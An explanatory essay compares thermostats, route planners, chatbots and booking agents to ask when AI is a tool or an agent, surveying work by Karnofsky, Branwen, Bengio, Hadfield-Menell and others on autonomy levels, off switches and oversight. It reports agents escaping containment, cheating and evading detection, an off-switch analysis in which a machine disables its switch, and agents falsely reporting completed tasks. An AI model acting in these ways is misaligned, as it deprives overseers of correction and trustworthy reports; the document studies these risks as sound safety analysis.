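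In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed three criteria for agency that make no reference to minds. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) lists them as interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. An interactive system changes its state in response to a stimulus. An autonomous one, in Floridi and Sanders's sense, can also change its state without a stimulus. An adaptable one can change the rules by which its state changes. A basic thermostat is only interactive. With a timer that lowers the heating at night and a program that learns when the family gets up, it arguably meets all three criteria.

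Floridi and Sanders hold that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the level at which someone describes it. A family with a learning thermostat sees its behaviour change, while its engineer sees a learning rule that stays the same. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to them, uses this difference between the user's view and the designer's view to limit their conclusions about morality. It argues that a machine following a table of instructions it cannot modify is not a moral agent, because from the designer's view it is clearly unlike a human, and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour.

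### A causal test

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. Like the tracking condition, this test concerns what a system would do in other circumstances.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can step left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left 10 per cent. If the mouse steps right, its chance of getting the cheese is

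0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it steps left, the chance is 0.30. Left becomes the better choice if someone starts putting the cheese there 90 per cent of the time, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong square three times out of four. A mouse that learns this over repeated trials and starts stepping left passes the test. A clockwork mouse that always steps right would have done just as well before the change, but it would keep stepping right afterwards.

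A thermostat is like the clockwork mouse. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler and leaves the wiring alone, the thermostat will switch the cooler on when the room gets cold and keep it on as the room gets colder. The thermostat responds to the temperature but not to a change in what its own action does. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with* the process that created it as an agent. They take a similar view of most systems that learn by trial and error. After training, the policy no longer changes and is generally not an agent by itself, although the training process is.

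Language models make this test harder to apply. Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents because humans usually adapt when someone informs them of a change, for instance in words. A booking agent running on a language model can also read a notice that a website's "Confirm" button now cancels the booking, and a competent one would presumably stop pressing it. So it might pass the test during a task even if nobody retrains the model.

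The causal test may also capture Karnofsky's concern about deception better than his own definition does. Suppose drivers began to turn left whenever a route planner told them to turn right. An ordinary planner would go on displaying the same directions, because its calculation doesn't take the drivers' reactions into account. A planner that started to display false directions so that these drivers would get home would pass the causal test, even though it still only displayed information. The drivers could then no longer assume that the screen showed the best route. A company can produce a similar effect more slowly if it keeps adjusting its planner according to which displays people obey.

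### Four scales in place of a line

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not look for a single dividing line. They rate systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions:

- *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without external direction or control.
- *Efficacy* is the capacity to affect an environment, adjusted for how consequential that environment is.
- *Goal complexity* runs from pursuing one goal directly, through balancing many sub-goals, to generating new goals without limit.
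- *Generality* is the range of tasks and settings in which the system works well.

The efficacy score combines judgements about the type of environment a system acts in and its impact there. The environment may be simulated, as in a game, "mediated", which means that people have to turn the system's outputs into effects, or physical. The impact may be constrained, intermediate or comprehensive. A constrained impact scores 1 in a simulated environment, 2 in a mediated one and 3 in a physical one. Each step up in impact adds a point, so comprehensive control of a physical environment scores 5. A system that can only observe scores 0 in any environment.

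AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, scores 3 for autonomy but only 1 for efficacy, because it affects nothing beyond the game. Waymo's self-driving car scores 4 for autonomy, 4 for efficacy and 4 for goal complexity, since it has to balance safety, speed and comfort while obeying traffic rules, but only 2 for generality. The chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 scores 2 for autonomy and efficacy and 3 for goal complexity and generality. There may be no single answer to whether the car or the chatbot is more of an agent, because the scores don't determine how much each of the four properties should count.

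These scales can give odd results in borderline cases. A thermostat scores 3 for efficacy because it has a small effect on a physical environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the same score to the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it can operate a computer. Online payments are also hard to place, because they move no physical object but take effect without further human action. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the efficacy scores as initial guidance and expect that different uses may need different weightings.

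### Four systems compared

The table applies these tests to a basic thermostat, a route planner, a chatbot without access to other software, and an agent that books and pays for travel. The chatbot's scores are the ones Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave ChatGPT-3.5. They did not rate the other three systems, so the scores for those are rough estimates based on their scales. Many of the other entries are also debatable.

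| Test | Thermostat | Route planner | Chatbot | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out the action it calculates | Yes | No | Mostly no | Yes |
| Has goals of its own, beyond those of its makers and users | No | No | No | No |
| Interactive, autonomous and adaptable (Floridi and Sanders) | Interactive only | Interactive only | Interactive, adapts within a conversation | Interactive, autonomous once started, adapts within a task |
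| Easier to predict if we assume a goal (Dennett) | Hardly | Slightly | Often | Yes |
| Would act differently if its actions had different effects (Kenton and colleagues) | No | No | Possibly, if told | Probably, if told |
| Autonomy / efficacy / goal complexity / generality | 1 / 3 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 / 2 / 1 | 2 / 2 / 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 / 4 / 2 |

The tests give the most conflicting results for the thermostat. It is an agent by Karnofsky's definition, because it acts, but it scores low on nearly every other test. Even its autonomy score is low, because it automates only one task, although it needs no supervision. Very simple machines can evidently act on a calculation, so people who worry about AI agents must have more than that in mind.

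The chatbot roughly reverses this pattern. It doesn't make bookings or move objects, but it can respond to complicated requests on many subjects, and asking what it is trying to do is often the best way to predict its next answer. The table lists "mostly no" for carrying out actions because the text itself is sometimes the action. A driver can decide not to follow a route on a screen, but a message that comforts or flatters a lonely user affects her as soon as she reads it, with no later step for her to refuse.

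The booking agent is an agent by almost every test, though it has no goals of its own in any strong sense. The route planner is a tool by every test. This makes it a clear example but perhaps a misleading one, since few of the systems people now argue about are so simple.

### Harari and Margaryan

In an interview on *The Daily Show*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari claimed that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". He called it the first technology that can make decisions and invent new ideas by itself, and warned that it could take power away from people. Margaryan (2025) quotes this claim in *AI is not an agent* and rejects it as an increasingly dominant error.

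Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, thinks that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself. She argues that machines currently cannot do these things. She also objects to calling AI a collaborator, because collaborators need comparable capacities for intention and moral responsibility. She prefers to call it an advanced tool, which should remain firmly under human control. She thinks the way people talk about AI influences how they design and regulate it. Following the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, she adds that when we seem to transfer agency to machines, we really transfer it to the people who design and control them.

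Harari's warning does not depend on machines having inner lives. If a government let software decide who receives a benefit, officials and applicants could lose power to it, or to whoever runs it. But his claim that AI is the *first* technology to make decisions is true only if "decision" means something more demanding than what a thermostat does when it turns on the heating.

Margaryan has a good case against treating software as a person's equal. However, her claim that AI should remain under human control is partly about what AI ought to be. Calling a booking agent a tool does not give the traveller control over a payment the agent has already made. Some systems also make plans and revise them when a step fails, which looks something like forethought and self-regulation. Margaryan could reply that forethought requires a mind, and examples of what software can do would not settle whether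 it has one.

Floridi agrees with part of each position. He describes AI as agency without intelligence, meaning that a system can act successfully in the world without understanding anything. He can therefore use Harari's word "agent" while denying, as Margaryan does, that the machine has human-like mental capacities. Margaryan would presumably object that action without forethought or intention is not agency.

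### Three meanings of "agent"

Much of this disagreement arises because "agent" has at least three meanings. It can mean software that acts, a being with intentions, or someone who can be blamed.

Engineers and companies usually use "agent" to mean software that acts. In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, a review for software engineers of 33 philosophical papers on the ethics of AI agents, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) caution that agency "means something rather different in philosophy". They quote another writer who uses "AI agent" purely as a technical term, with no implication about moral agency. Ranisch and Salloch use the word in a similar way when they write that a network of medical AI agents "acts, not merely informs", for example by ordering tests. We can tell whether software is an agent in this sense by checking what it does.

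Philosophers more often use "agent" to mean a being with intentions. Ranisch and Salloch give the standard definition of agency as the capacity to act intentionally, which many philosophers explain in terms of mental states such as beliefs and desires. Some reject that explanation and attribute intentions to AI systems because they think these systems can act for reasons. Whether agency requires consciousness is also unresolved. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel deliberately avoid the issue. Their account allows a robot that finds its way around a room to be an agent, even if it has no humanlike beliefs about the room.

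Blame normally requires more than intention. A two-year-old who pushes a vase off a table may intend to, but we don't blame her as we would an adult. Brey (2014) proposes calling artefacts with moral implications "moral factors" instead of moral agents. He expects that some future robots may be able to deliberate about morality but will probably still lack important features of human agents. Floridi and Sanders, by contrast, defend a "mind-less morality" in which artificial systems can be moral agents without feelings or other mental states.

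People can draw bad inferences when they confuse these meanings. A travel company might tell a customer that "the agent" booked the wrong dates, as though software could take the blame because it can act. The company should instead ask which people are to blame. The opposite mistake is to argue that a system can't get out of control because it has no intentions. The thermostat with the cooler has no intentions either, but it could still freeze the pipes.

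Harari and Margaryan can therefore both be largely right. Harari fears that AI could take power from people, which requires only software that acts. Margaryan denies that AI is a being with intentions or that it shares moral responsibility with its users.

### Kind, degree or deployment

If an agent is a being with intentions, tools and agents may well differ in kind. That is at least the natural view for anyone who thinks that intentions require a mind and that machines don't have one. Ranisch and Salloch note that other writers prefer the word "agenticness", which allows for a spectrum.

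Whether software acts as a tool or an agent depends first on how people deploy it. IBM's Watson gave spoken answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but Karnofsky points out that it could just as easily have displayed its best candidate answers with a score for each. In Karnofsky and Tallinn, Tallinn adds that someone could connect a system that only makes predictions to a trivial "master" program, which repeatedly queries it for the best next action and carries that action out. Together, the two can become a powerful agent with little change to the calculation.

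People often turn tools into agents in ordinary software. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator describes first writing a program that answers a question, then, once it does so reliably, letting it act with as little human input as possible. He says that learning to do this safely took long experience and many errors, and that he still gets surprises. Whether such pressures will eventually turn most AI tools into agents is a separate question.

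The same system can be an agent for some steps of a task and a tool for others. Suppose booking software takes 40 steps to arrange a trip, and the traveller has told it to ask her before it pays. By Karnofsky's definition, the software acts as an agent for 39 steps and as a tool for the payment. If she then allows it to make payments under £50 without asking, it becomes an agent for those payments too. So asking which steps a system carries out by itself is often more useful than asking whether the whole product is a tool. One of the papers that Cheong and colleagues reviewed similarly separates technical autonomy from decisional autonomy. An AI research assistant that works for hours without supervision and then hands over a report has a lot of technical autonomy but may have little decisional autonomy.

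Whether a system is an agent depends both on how it is deployed and on whether it can use the powers it is given. A route planner with access to a bank account still could not arrange a holiday. But a sufficiently capable model can advise one customer as a tool and act for another as an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accordingly treat an agent's profile as changing with its tools and surroundings, even when the underlying model stays the same.

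The person's behaviour is also part of the deployment. Kenton and colleagues note that humans can be almost perfect agents in some contexts and "manipulable like tools in others". If the traveller approves every payment request without reading it, her booking agent is only nominally a tool for that step.

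## Can AI be kept a tool?

A traveller who uses her booking software only as a tool can check the whole plan and correct a wrong date before she pays. She can also refuse a plan for reasons she never told the software, such as a bad memory of the town. Because she makes the booking herself, the tracing condition is easier to meet.

Holden Karnofsky hoped that even very capable AI could remain a tool. LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the debate, describes tool AI as a way to get some of the benefits of general AI without the dangers of letting it act autonomously. Critics reply that human approval may be a weak safeguard, and that people will choose agents anyway.

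### When nobody can check the plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that Karnofsky had criticised, replied to him in 2012 that users may be unable to check a program's advice. A chess program might tell a player that she will lose unless she moves a pawn, but the full explanation would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. A planning program might similarly recommend a DNA sequence that will produce a protein to cure cancer, and nobody could confirm this by reading the sequence. The user can still refuse the advice, but she has no good basis for deciding whether to.

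Requiring plans that people understand may not be enough to keep AI a tool. A program can explain a plan in many ways, so it needs some method of choosing what to display, and Yudkowsky argued that the obvious methods go wrong. For example, if a planner helps a traveller who is afraid of flying and scores its reports by how good her trip turns out to be, the best report may be one that understates the turbulence. If it scores them by how accurately she foresees what will happen, a dull trip with no surprises may score higher than a better one. In both cases, the planner influences her even though it only displays text.

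Yudkowsky allowed that a planner of this kind might be the best approach, but he thought building it safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

His objection is strongest for plans that people have to accept whole. Many plans, though, are easy to check even when they are hard to find. A computer may need hours to find a rota that suits 30 nurses, but the ward manager can check in minutes that nobody works two shifts in a row. Chemists can test a protein in a dish and then in animals before any patient receives it, although they will find only the problems they test for. A cautious user can refuse every plan she cannot assess, which keeps her in control but gives up much of what a very capable system could offer.

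### Oracles and unintended plans

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes four types of system. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign pursues broad, long-term goals on its own. A tool, in his sense, is software that isn't designed to pursue goals.

Oracles have some clear advantages, since engineers can confine them and people can easily check some of their answers. But *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay (since revised), lists several problems that Bostrom raised. An oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. It could interpret its limits differently as it learned more. Even an oracle that worked perfectly would give its owner great power, which the owner could abuse.

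The first two problems arise only if the oracle has a goal, such as being right as often as possible over many years. Bostrom's main worry about tools, however, is how they search for plans. A program that searches widely enough may find a plan that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody intended. For example, if a hospital asks for shorter waiting lists, the program might propose that the hospital stop adding patients to them. A manager would reject that, but she might not notice that a proposed rota moves difficult cases to a clinic whose waiting times nobody records. So even if Karnofsky is right that a tool has no motive to deceive, its user can still approve a harmful plan.

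### Why agents might win anyway

Branwen argues that people will abandon tools even if tools are safer, because agents are more useful and learn better.

The economic argument starts from the time spent waiting for a person. Suppose a booking takes an hour, with 50 minutes for the software's search and 10 for the traveller's review. If the search becomes ten times faster, the whole process takes 15 minutes, and her review accounts for two-thirds of it. However fast the software gets, the process will never take less than 10 minutes. Firms whose programs trade shares in fractions of a second can't accept such a delay. Yudkowsky had made a related point about ordinary software, most of which runs without a person's approval, as when a car applies stability control without the driver's approval.

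The history of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers, also supports the argument. In Branwen's account, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players contributed mainly by choosing among moves the programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, sometimes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now mostly help by preparing openings.

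Chess is a favourable case for this argument because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. People have more to contribute when their goals are still unsettled. A traveller, for example, may not know what she wants until she sees the options, so her review can improve the plan even if the software is better at finding flights.

A program that chooses what to examine next can learn much faster than one that receives a fixed set of examples. Suppose engineers want to know at which of 1,024 temperature settings a part begins to fail. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time takes 10 tests, while picking settings at random typically takes hundreds.

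Branwen finds the same advantage throughout machine learning. Programs do better when they can choose which parts of an image to process, how long to work on a problem and which examples to train on. AlphaGo, for example, first learned to predict human players' moves, but became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in human games. Branwen also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only communicate. He concedes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

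But most of these "actions" take place inside a computer. A diagnostic aid that processes a blurred part of an X-ray a second time has chosen a computation, but it hasn't treated anybody, and by Karnofsky's definition it is still a tool. So the argument shows that software learns better when it has some choice over its own data and computations, but it is a much weaker case for giving software power over bank accounts or patients. The hard cases are skills that require practice in the world. A robotic arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so it has little to learn from unless it can repeat its best attempts and improve on them. It could still practise in a simulation or a closed laboratory, though.

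### Services in place of one agent

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative to a single, very capable agent. Society would use many systems that each perform a limited task, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or looking for faults in another system's design. Developing new services could itself be a service, so AI could speed up AI research without any one system pursuing long-term goals of its own. Branwen lists the report as an example of the dissenting view that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency.

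For the traveller, one service might find flights, another compare hotels and a third check the itinerary for mistakes. She would still have to combine their results. If she found this tedious, she would probably want another service to do it, and that service would look much like the booking agent. Drexler can accept this because his model allows for agents with limited tasks. He disputes the assumption that general capability requires one unified agent. Dividing the work would limit how much any one system controls, but it wouldn't guarantee that a person sees the plan before anything happens.

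### An AI that only predicts

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more radical design called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses these theories to estimate how likely an answer to a question is to be true.

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (Bengio et al., 2025) divides agency into intelligence, the range of actions a system can take, and the pursuit of goals. It argues that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI system. The paper proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and its only action would be to report probabilities.

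Scientist AI would also consider every plausible theory. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, and a proposed action has a 60 per cent chance of causing serious harm under one and no chance under the other. A system that settles on a single theory might report no risk, while Scientist AI would report 30 per cent, the average of the two.

The design includes an answer to Branwen's argument about learning. Scientist AI could rank possible experiments by how much each would reduce its uncertainty, and people would then carry them out. Bengio and colleagues also draw a different lesson from AlphaGo, attributing its success to its ability to generate unlimited practice games from the rules. On this view, a system that has worked out the rules of some field could practise without acting in the world. But Go's nine rules fit on one page of code, and AlphaGo was given them. Bengio and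 colleagues acknowledge that this approach has generally done less well where a system must learn how its environment works.

The main result since then is theoretical. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal argument that training would rarely produce a dangerous predictor. It depends on two features of the training:

- The data would distinguish facts from claims. If a web page said that a vaccine was dangerous, the system would learn that somebody had made this claim, and would treat the truth of the claim as an open question.
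- Training would never reward a prediction for what happened after people saw it.

A predictor could cause serious harm only if it underestimated danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Such predictors should be rare to begin with, and nothing in the training would favour them.

The proof concerns a design and depends heavily on its assumptions. The paper sets requirements for preparing the data but gives no finished algorithm for it. The proof also does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded to develop the system, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to a sympathetic magazine article, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

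The first of these products is supposed to monitor other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm, and block the action if the probability exceeds a limit. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the predictor forecasts the consequences of an action an agent proposes, such as installing a software patch. This could make agents safer, but it is different from keeping AI a tool. A person might set the limit, but a second machine would check the agent's plans, and the person would not see each one.

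Users could also turn the predictor into an agent with the kind of simple master program Tallinn described. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of the system to block dangerous requests, but they say technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties.

### A limit on autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) accepts that people will use agents but argues that developers should stop short of full autonomy. It distinguishes five levels of autonomy, which the table below applies to booking software.

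| Level | What the AI model decides | Booking software at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarises hotel reviews |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths to follow | Sends a request to the flight search or the train search |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | Chooses the dates and price limit for a hotel search |
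| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Searches, compares and books until the trip is complete |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes its own program to use a website that its developers never connected |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people increase as users hand over more control. Up to the fourth level, developers still decide which functions exist, so they can block some kinds of harm in advance. An agent that writes and runs its own code might get around those limits. The researchers find no clear benefit that would justify this risk. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could help researchers understand intelligence, or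 compensate for human error and irrationality.

The proposed limit is hard to apply. Coding assistants routinely write and run new code, usually within restrictions set by developers or users. Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", so whether an assistant is fully autonomous depends largely on how well its constraints hold. The levels also don't account for how much damage the software can do. A fourth-level agent with access to a bank account could empty it without writing any code.

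### What companies have sold

Branwen's economic prediction has held up well so far. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser to carry out tasks for its users. According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year by November 2025, six months after its general release, and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. These figures show that people pay for agents, but not how much users let the agents do without approval.

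The dangers have also become more concrete. In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyber attacks.

But tools have sold well too. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and most of them were presumably asking for answers or text rather than delegating long tasks. Chatbots became useful for a wide range of subjects while they could do very little on their own. This fits Karnofsky's expectations better than the view that general capability requires agency.

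The success of agents doesn't show that systems like Scientist AI are unworkable. LawZero started with $40 million, a tiny fraction of what the large AI companies spend, and nobody has yet tried to build such a system at their scale. A well-funded attempt that failed would be much better evidence for Branwen's argument about learning.

Whether people buy a tool or an agent also depends on who pays for mistakes. Suppose an agent saves a customer £10 worth of time on each booking, but one booking in 50 goes wrong and costs £1,000. Mistakes then cost an average of £20 per booking. If the customer pays for them, she would do better to review each plan herself, provided she catches most of the mistakes. If hotels or other travellers pay, she would still prefer the agent. Liability rules could therefore make tools more competitive without any technical breakthrough.

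### When advice decides the outcome

A system that only gives advice can still determine what happens if people always follow it. Bengio and colleagues (2025) discuss predictions that make themselves come true. For example, a diagnostic aid might give an unconscious patient a 5 per cent chance of recovery. The doctor stops treatment, the patient dies, and the prediction looks accurate. If the aid had given a 60 per cent chance, the doctor would have continued treatment and the patient might have recovered, so that prediction would have looked accurate too. An objective based only on accuracy provides no basis for choosing between the two predictions.

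Bengio and colleagues suggest asking about a hypothetical situation in which the prediction has no influence. The doctor could ask how likely the patient is to recover if treatment continues and nobody sees the answer. This helps as long as the situation is possible. The probability of recovery under some condition is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the condition. If the system's data rule out the condition, the calculation divides zero by zero and can't determine an answer.

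Advice that is right for each user can also make all of them worse off. Branwen mentions complaints that navigation apps do this to traffic, through Braess's paradox. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a town by two routes. Each route has a main road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow bridge that takes one minute for every 100 cars. If the drivers split evenly, each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then an app shows everyone a back lane that connects the two bridges and takes almost no time. The first drivers to use both bridges take only about 40 minutes, so others switch. Once all 4,000 have switched, the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by going back to an old route, because that would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

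The app in this example doesn't account for its own effect on traffic, but other systems learn from the effects of their advice. Branwen notes that YouTube's recommendation system moved from predicting the next video to reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system based on the results of its choices. The system still only recommends videos, but its training rewards it for changing what people do, which is the kind of feedback LawZero wants to exclude.

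The traveller's planner could steer her in a simpler way. Suppose it finds 200 hotels, displays three, and she always books the top one. Whoever designed the ranking effectively chooses where she stays. She can still look at the other two before she pays. But if she never does, she will end up in the same hotel as she would if an agent had booked the top one for her.

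## What does control require when the assistant acts by itself?

A traveller who lets an agent book her trip may not see the plan until her money has been spent. Designers can give her back some control without making the agent less capable. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that a developer can build the same agent, with the same model and tools, to work at any of five levels of autonomy. These levels depend on the user's role, whereas Mitchell and colleagues ranked agents by what the software decides. The table applies the five levels to the trip.

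| Level | User's role | How the trip gets arranged | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She plans and searches, and the agent summarises reviews or suggests search terms | Nothing happens unless she requests or approves it |
| 2 | Collaborator | They draw up a plan together and divide the work | She can edit the agent's work and take over any step |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and books, and asks about her preferences as it goes | She can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
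| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts her only about passwords, problems it can't solve and consequential actions such as payments | She can choose in advance which actions need approval, and can reject those |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision and finds its own way round obstacles | She can read a log and press an emergency off switch |

The user probably loses the most control between levels 2 and 3. If she dislikes the agent's choice of hotel, she can change it herself as a collaborator at level 2, but as a consultant at level 3 she has to send a message and hope that the agent gets it right. At level 3 the agent might ask what she wants from a hotel, while at level 4 it picks one, asks her to confirm, and offers others only if she refuses.

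Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see a possible use for it in closed simulations, or where people demonstrably make the results worse by intervening.

They also propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent operates. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and would have to renew the certificate if the agent gained new tools or moved to a new setting. To find the level, testers would first run the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it failed, they would add approvals, then advice, and so on until it succeeded often enough. This seems to measure how much help an agent needs more than how much control its user has. An agent that can finish every task alone would be rated level 5, even if its user could take over at any moment.

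The levels also describe what a user can do, which may differ from what she does. Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep approvers from approving everything without reading it. They worry that a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

### When should an agent ask first?

An agent at level 3 or 4 needs a way to decide when to consult its user. If it treats her instructions as a complete description of what she wants, it has little to gain from asking. Researchers have instead proposed building agents around an assistance game, known technically as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The person and the machine both aim at the result that is best for the person, but the machine starts out uncertain what that is and has to learn it from what she says and does. If she turns down a cheap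 flight at six in the morning, for example, the agent should infer that she may care more about sleep than it had assumed.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) uses this idea to work out when a machine would let a person switch it off. The worry behind the paper is that a machine with any goal has a reason to stay on. As co-author Stuart Russell had put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In the game, the machine can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

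Suppose the agent has found a package trip that it can't cancel later. It estimates a probability of 0.6 that the package suits the traveller, which would be worth +10 to her, and a probability of 0.4 that it clashes with something she hasn't mentioned, which would be worth −20. The three choices then have these expected values:

- Booking at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
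- Asking her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, if she always judges correctly.

Asking is best because she approves the package if it suits her and blocks it if it doesn't. Asking would still be best if the agent were 90 per cent sure that the package suited her, since booking at once would then be worth 7 and asking 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally if the person is perfectly rational. The machine never does better by bypassing her, and it does strictly better by waiting for her decision if it is unsure whether the action would be good or bad for her. Her decision gives it information, and information that takes no effort to obtain never lowers the expected value of a choice.

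Real people make mistakes. If the traveller judges correctly with probability *p*, asking her is worth

0.6 × *p* × 10 + 0.4 × (1 − *p*) × (−20) = 14*p* − 8.

Asking her is better than switching off only if *p* is more than about 0.57. Asking is worth −1 if she decides by tossing a coin, and −2 if she approves everything, which is the same as booking without her.

The more confident the agent is, the more reliable the user's judgement must be for asking to be worthwhile. When the agent is 90 per cent sure of the package, asking is worth 11*p* − 2, which exceeds the 7 from booking at once only if *p* is above about 0.82. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. The consequence is harder to accept for adults, because an agent that rated its user's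 judgement poorly would have the same reason to act without asking her.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) objects that a machine cannot always trust the person to be rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had allowed for some irrationality, but in their model people err mostly when little is at stake, whereas a tired traveller may make large mistakes as well as small ones. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person signals her preferences, and the machine interprets the signal with a learned model. If her rationality is limited, the machine will leave the off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. A machine whose model produces a single estimate, with no measure of uncertainty, may therefore disable its off switch.

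The assistant also needs the right amount of uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective, and that extra uncertainty reduces effectiveness more when the machine has more actions to choose from. An AI travel agent chooses among thousands of flights and hotels, so it could easily ask the user too many questions.

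The game also has only one round, and the machine can learn what the person wants only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that if the machine had other sources of information, it might do better to disable the switch, consult those sources, and decide for itself. An agent with access to the traveller's email has such a source. Finally, the game assumes that the machine already aims to benefit her. It shows why such a machine would accept correction, but engineers still have to build one.

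### Following instructions and missing the purpose

An agent can ask at sensible moments, do what its user says each time, and still fail her. Suppose the traveller has a talk at nine on Tuesday morning. She tells the agent she would rather not fly the evening before, so it finds a flight that lands at half past seven that morning. Later she asks it to save money on transfers, and it replaces the taxi with a bus that takes two hours. Each change follows her latest instruction, but she arrives half an hour late for her talk.

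Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain such failures by distinguishing proximal from distal reasons. The agent responded to the proximal reasons, a later flight and a cheaper transfer, but not to the distal one, which was to give the talk. In their example, an agent manages the correspondence of a woman who leads a research group. It declines many meetings, each for a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. Over a week, however, most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice. She considers supervising students one of her main duties and would be dismayed by the pattern, but no single refusal would have alerted her to it.

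Neither of the usual ways of overseeing the agent works well here. If she approved each reply, she might as well write them herself. If she reviewed the pattern once a month, the students would already have lost their meetings. Baum and colleagues therefore want her to do much of the work before the agent starts. They call this anticipatory oversight. She writes down what they call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content. For the trip it might look like this:

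- *Purposes*: arrive rested and in time to give the talk, and save money only where this doesn't put the talk at risk.
- *Authorisation boundaries*: spend up to £900, read the calendar, and do not open the email account.
- *Considerations*: prefer trains where practical, and respect the employer's travel rules.
- *Escalation triggers*: stop and ask if the plan leaves less than three hours between landing and the talk, or if no option fits.

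With this agenda, the agent would have stopped to ask when it found the morning flight, before it got to the bus. After the trip, she reads what it did, notices what she forgot to write down, and revises the agenda for next time. The research leader might discover only then that she wants students to have priority.

This changes what the two conditions for meaningful human control require. Tracking requires the agent's behaviour to change when the agenda changes. Baum and colleagues think this also answers Veluwenkamp's worry that facts which count for or against an action may not be any particular person's reasons. The duty to supervise these students belongs to the research leader because she is their supervisor, so an agent that tracks this duty is tracking *her* reasons. Baum and colleagues concede that this answer covers only cases where someone holds such a role. Tracing now depends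 on whether her agenda was adequate to her role and whether she inspected and revised it as carefully as the risks required, rather than on whether she could have foreseen the particular refusal that harmed a student.

The software must also be able to represent reasons that have exceptions, which a flat list of rules would lose. It must keep records that a person can read and that reveal patterns across many actions. Revisions must take effect quickly enough to matter. Baum and colleagues say that if current systems can't meet these conditions, organisations should postpone high-risk uses. They cite a test by Natalie Shapira and colleagues in which working agents reported that they had completed tasks when they had not. A traveller who inspects only the agent's summary would miss the false report.

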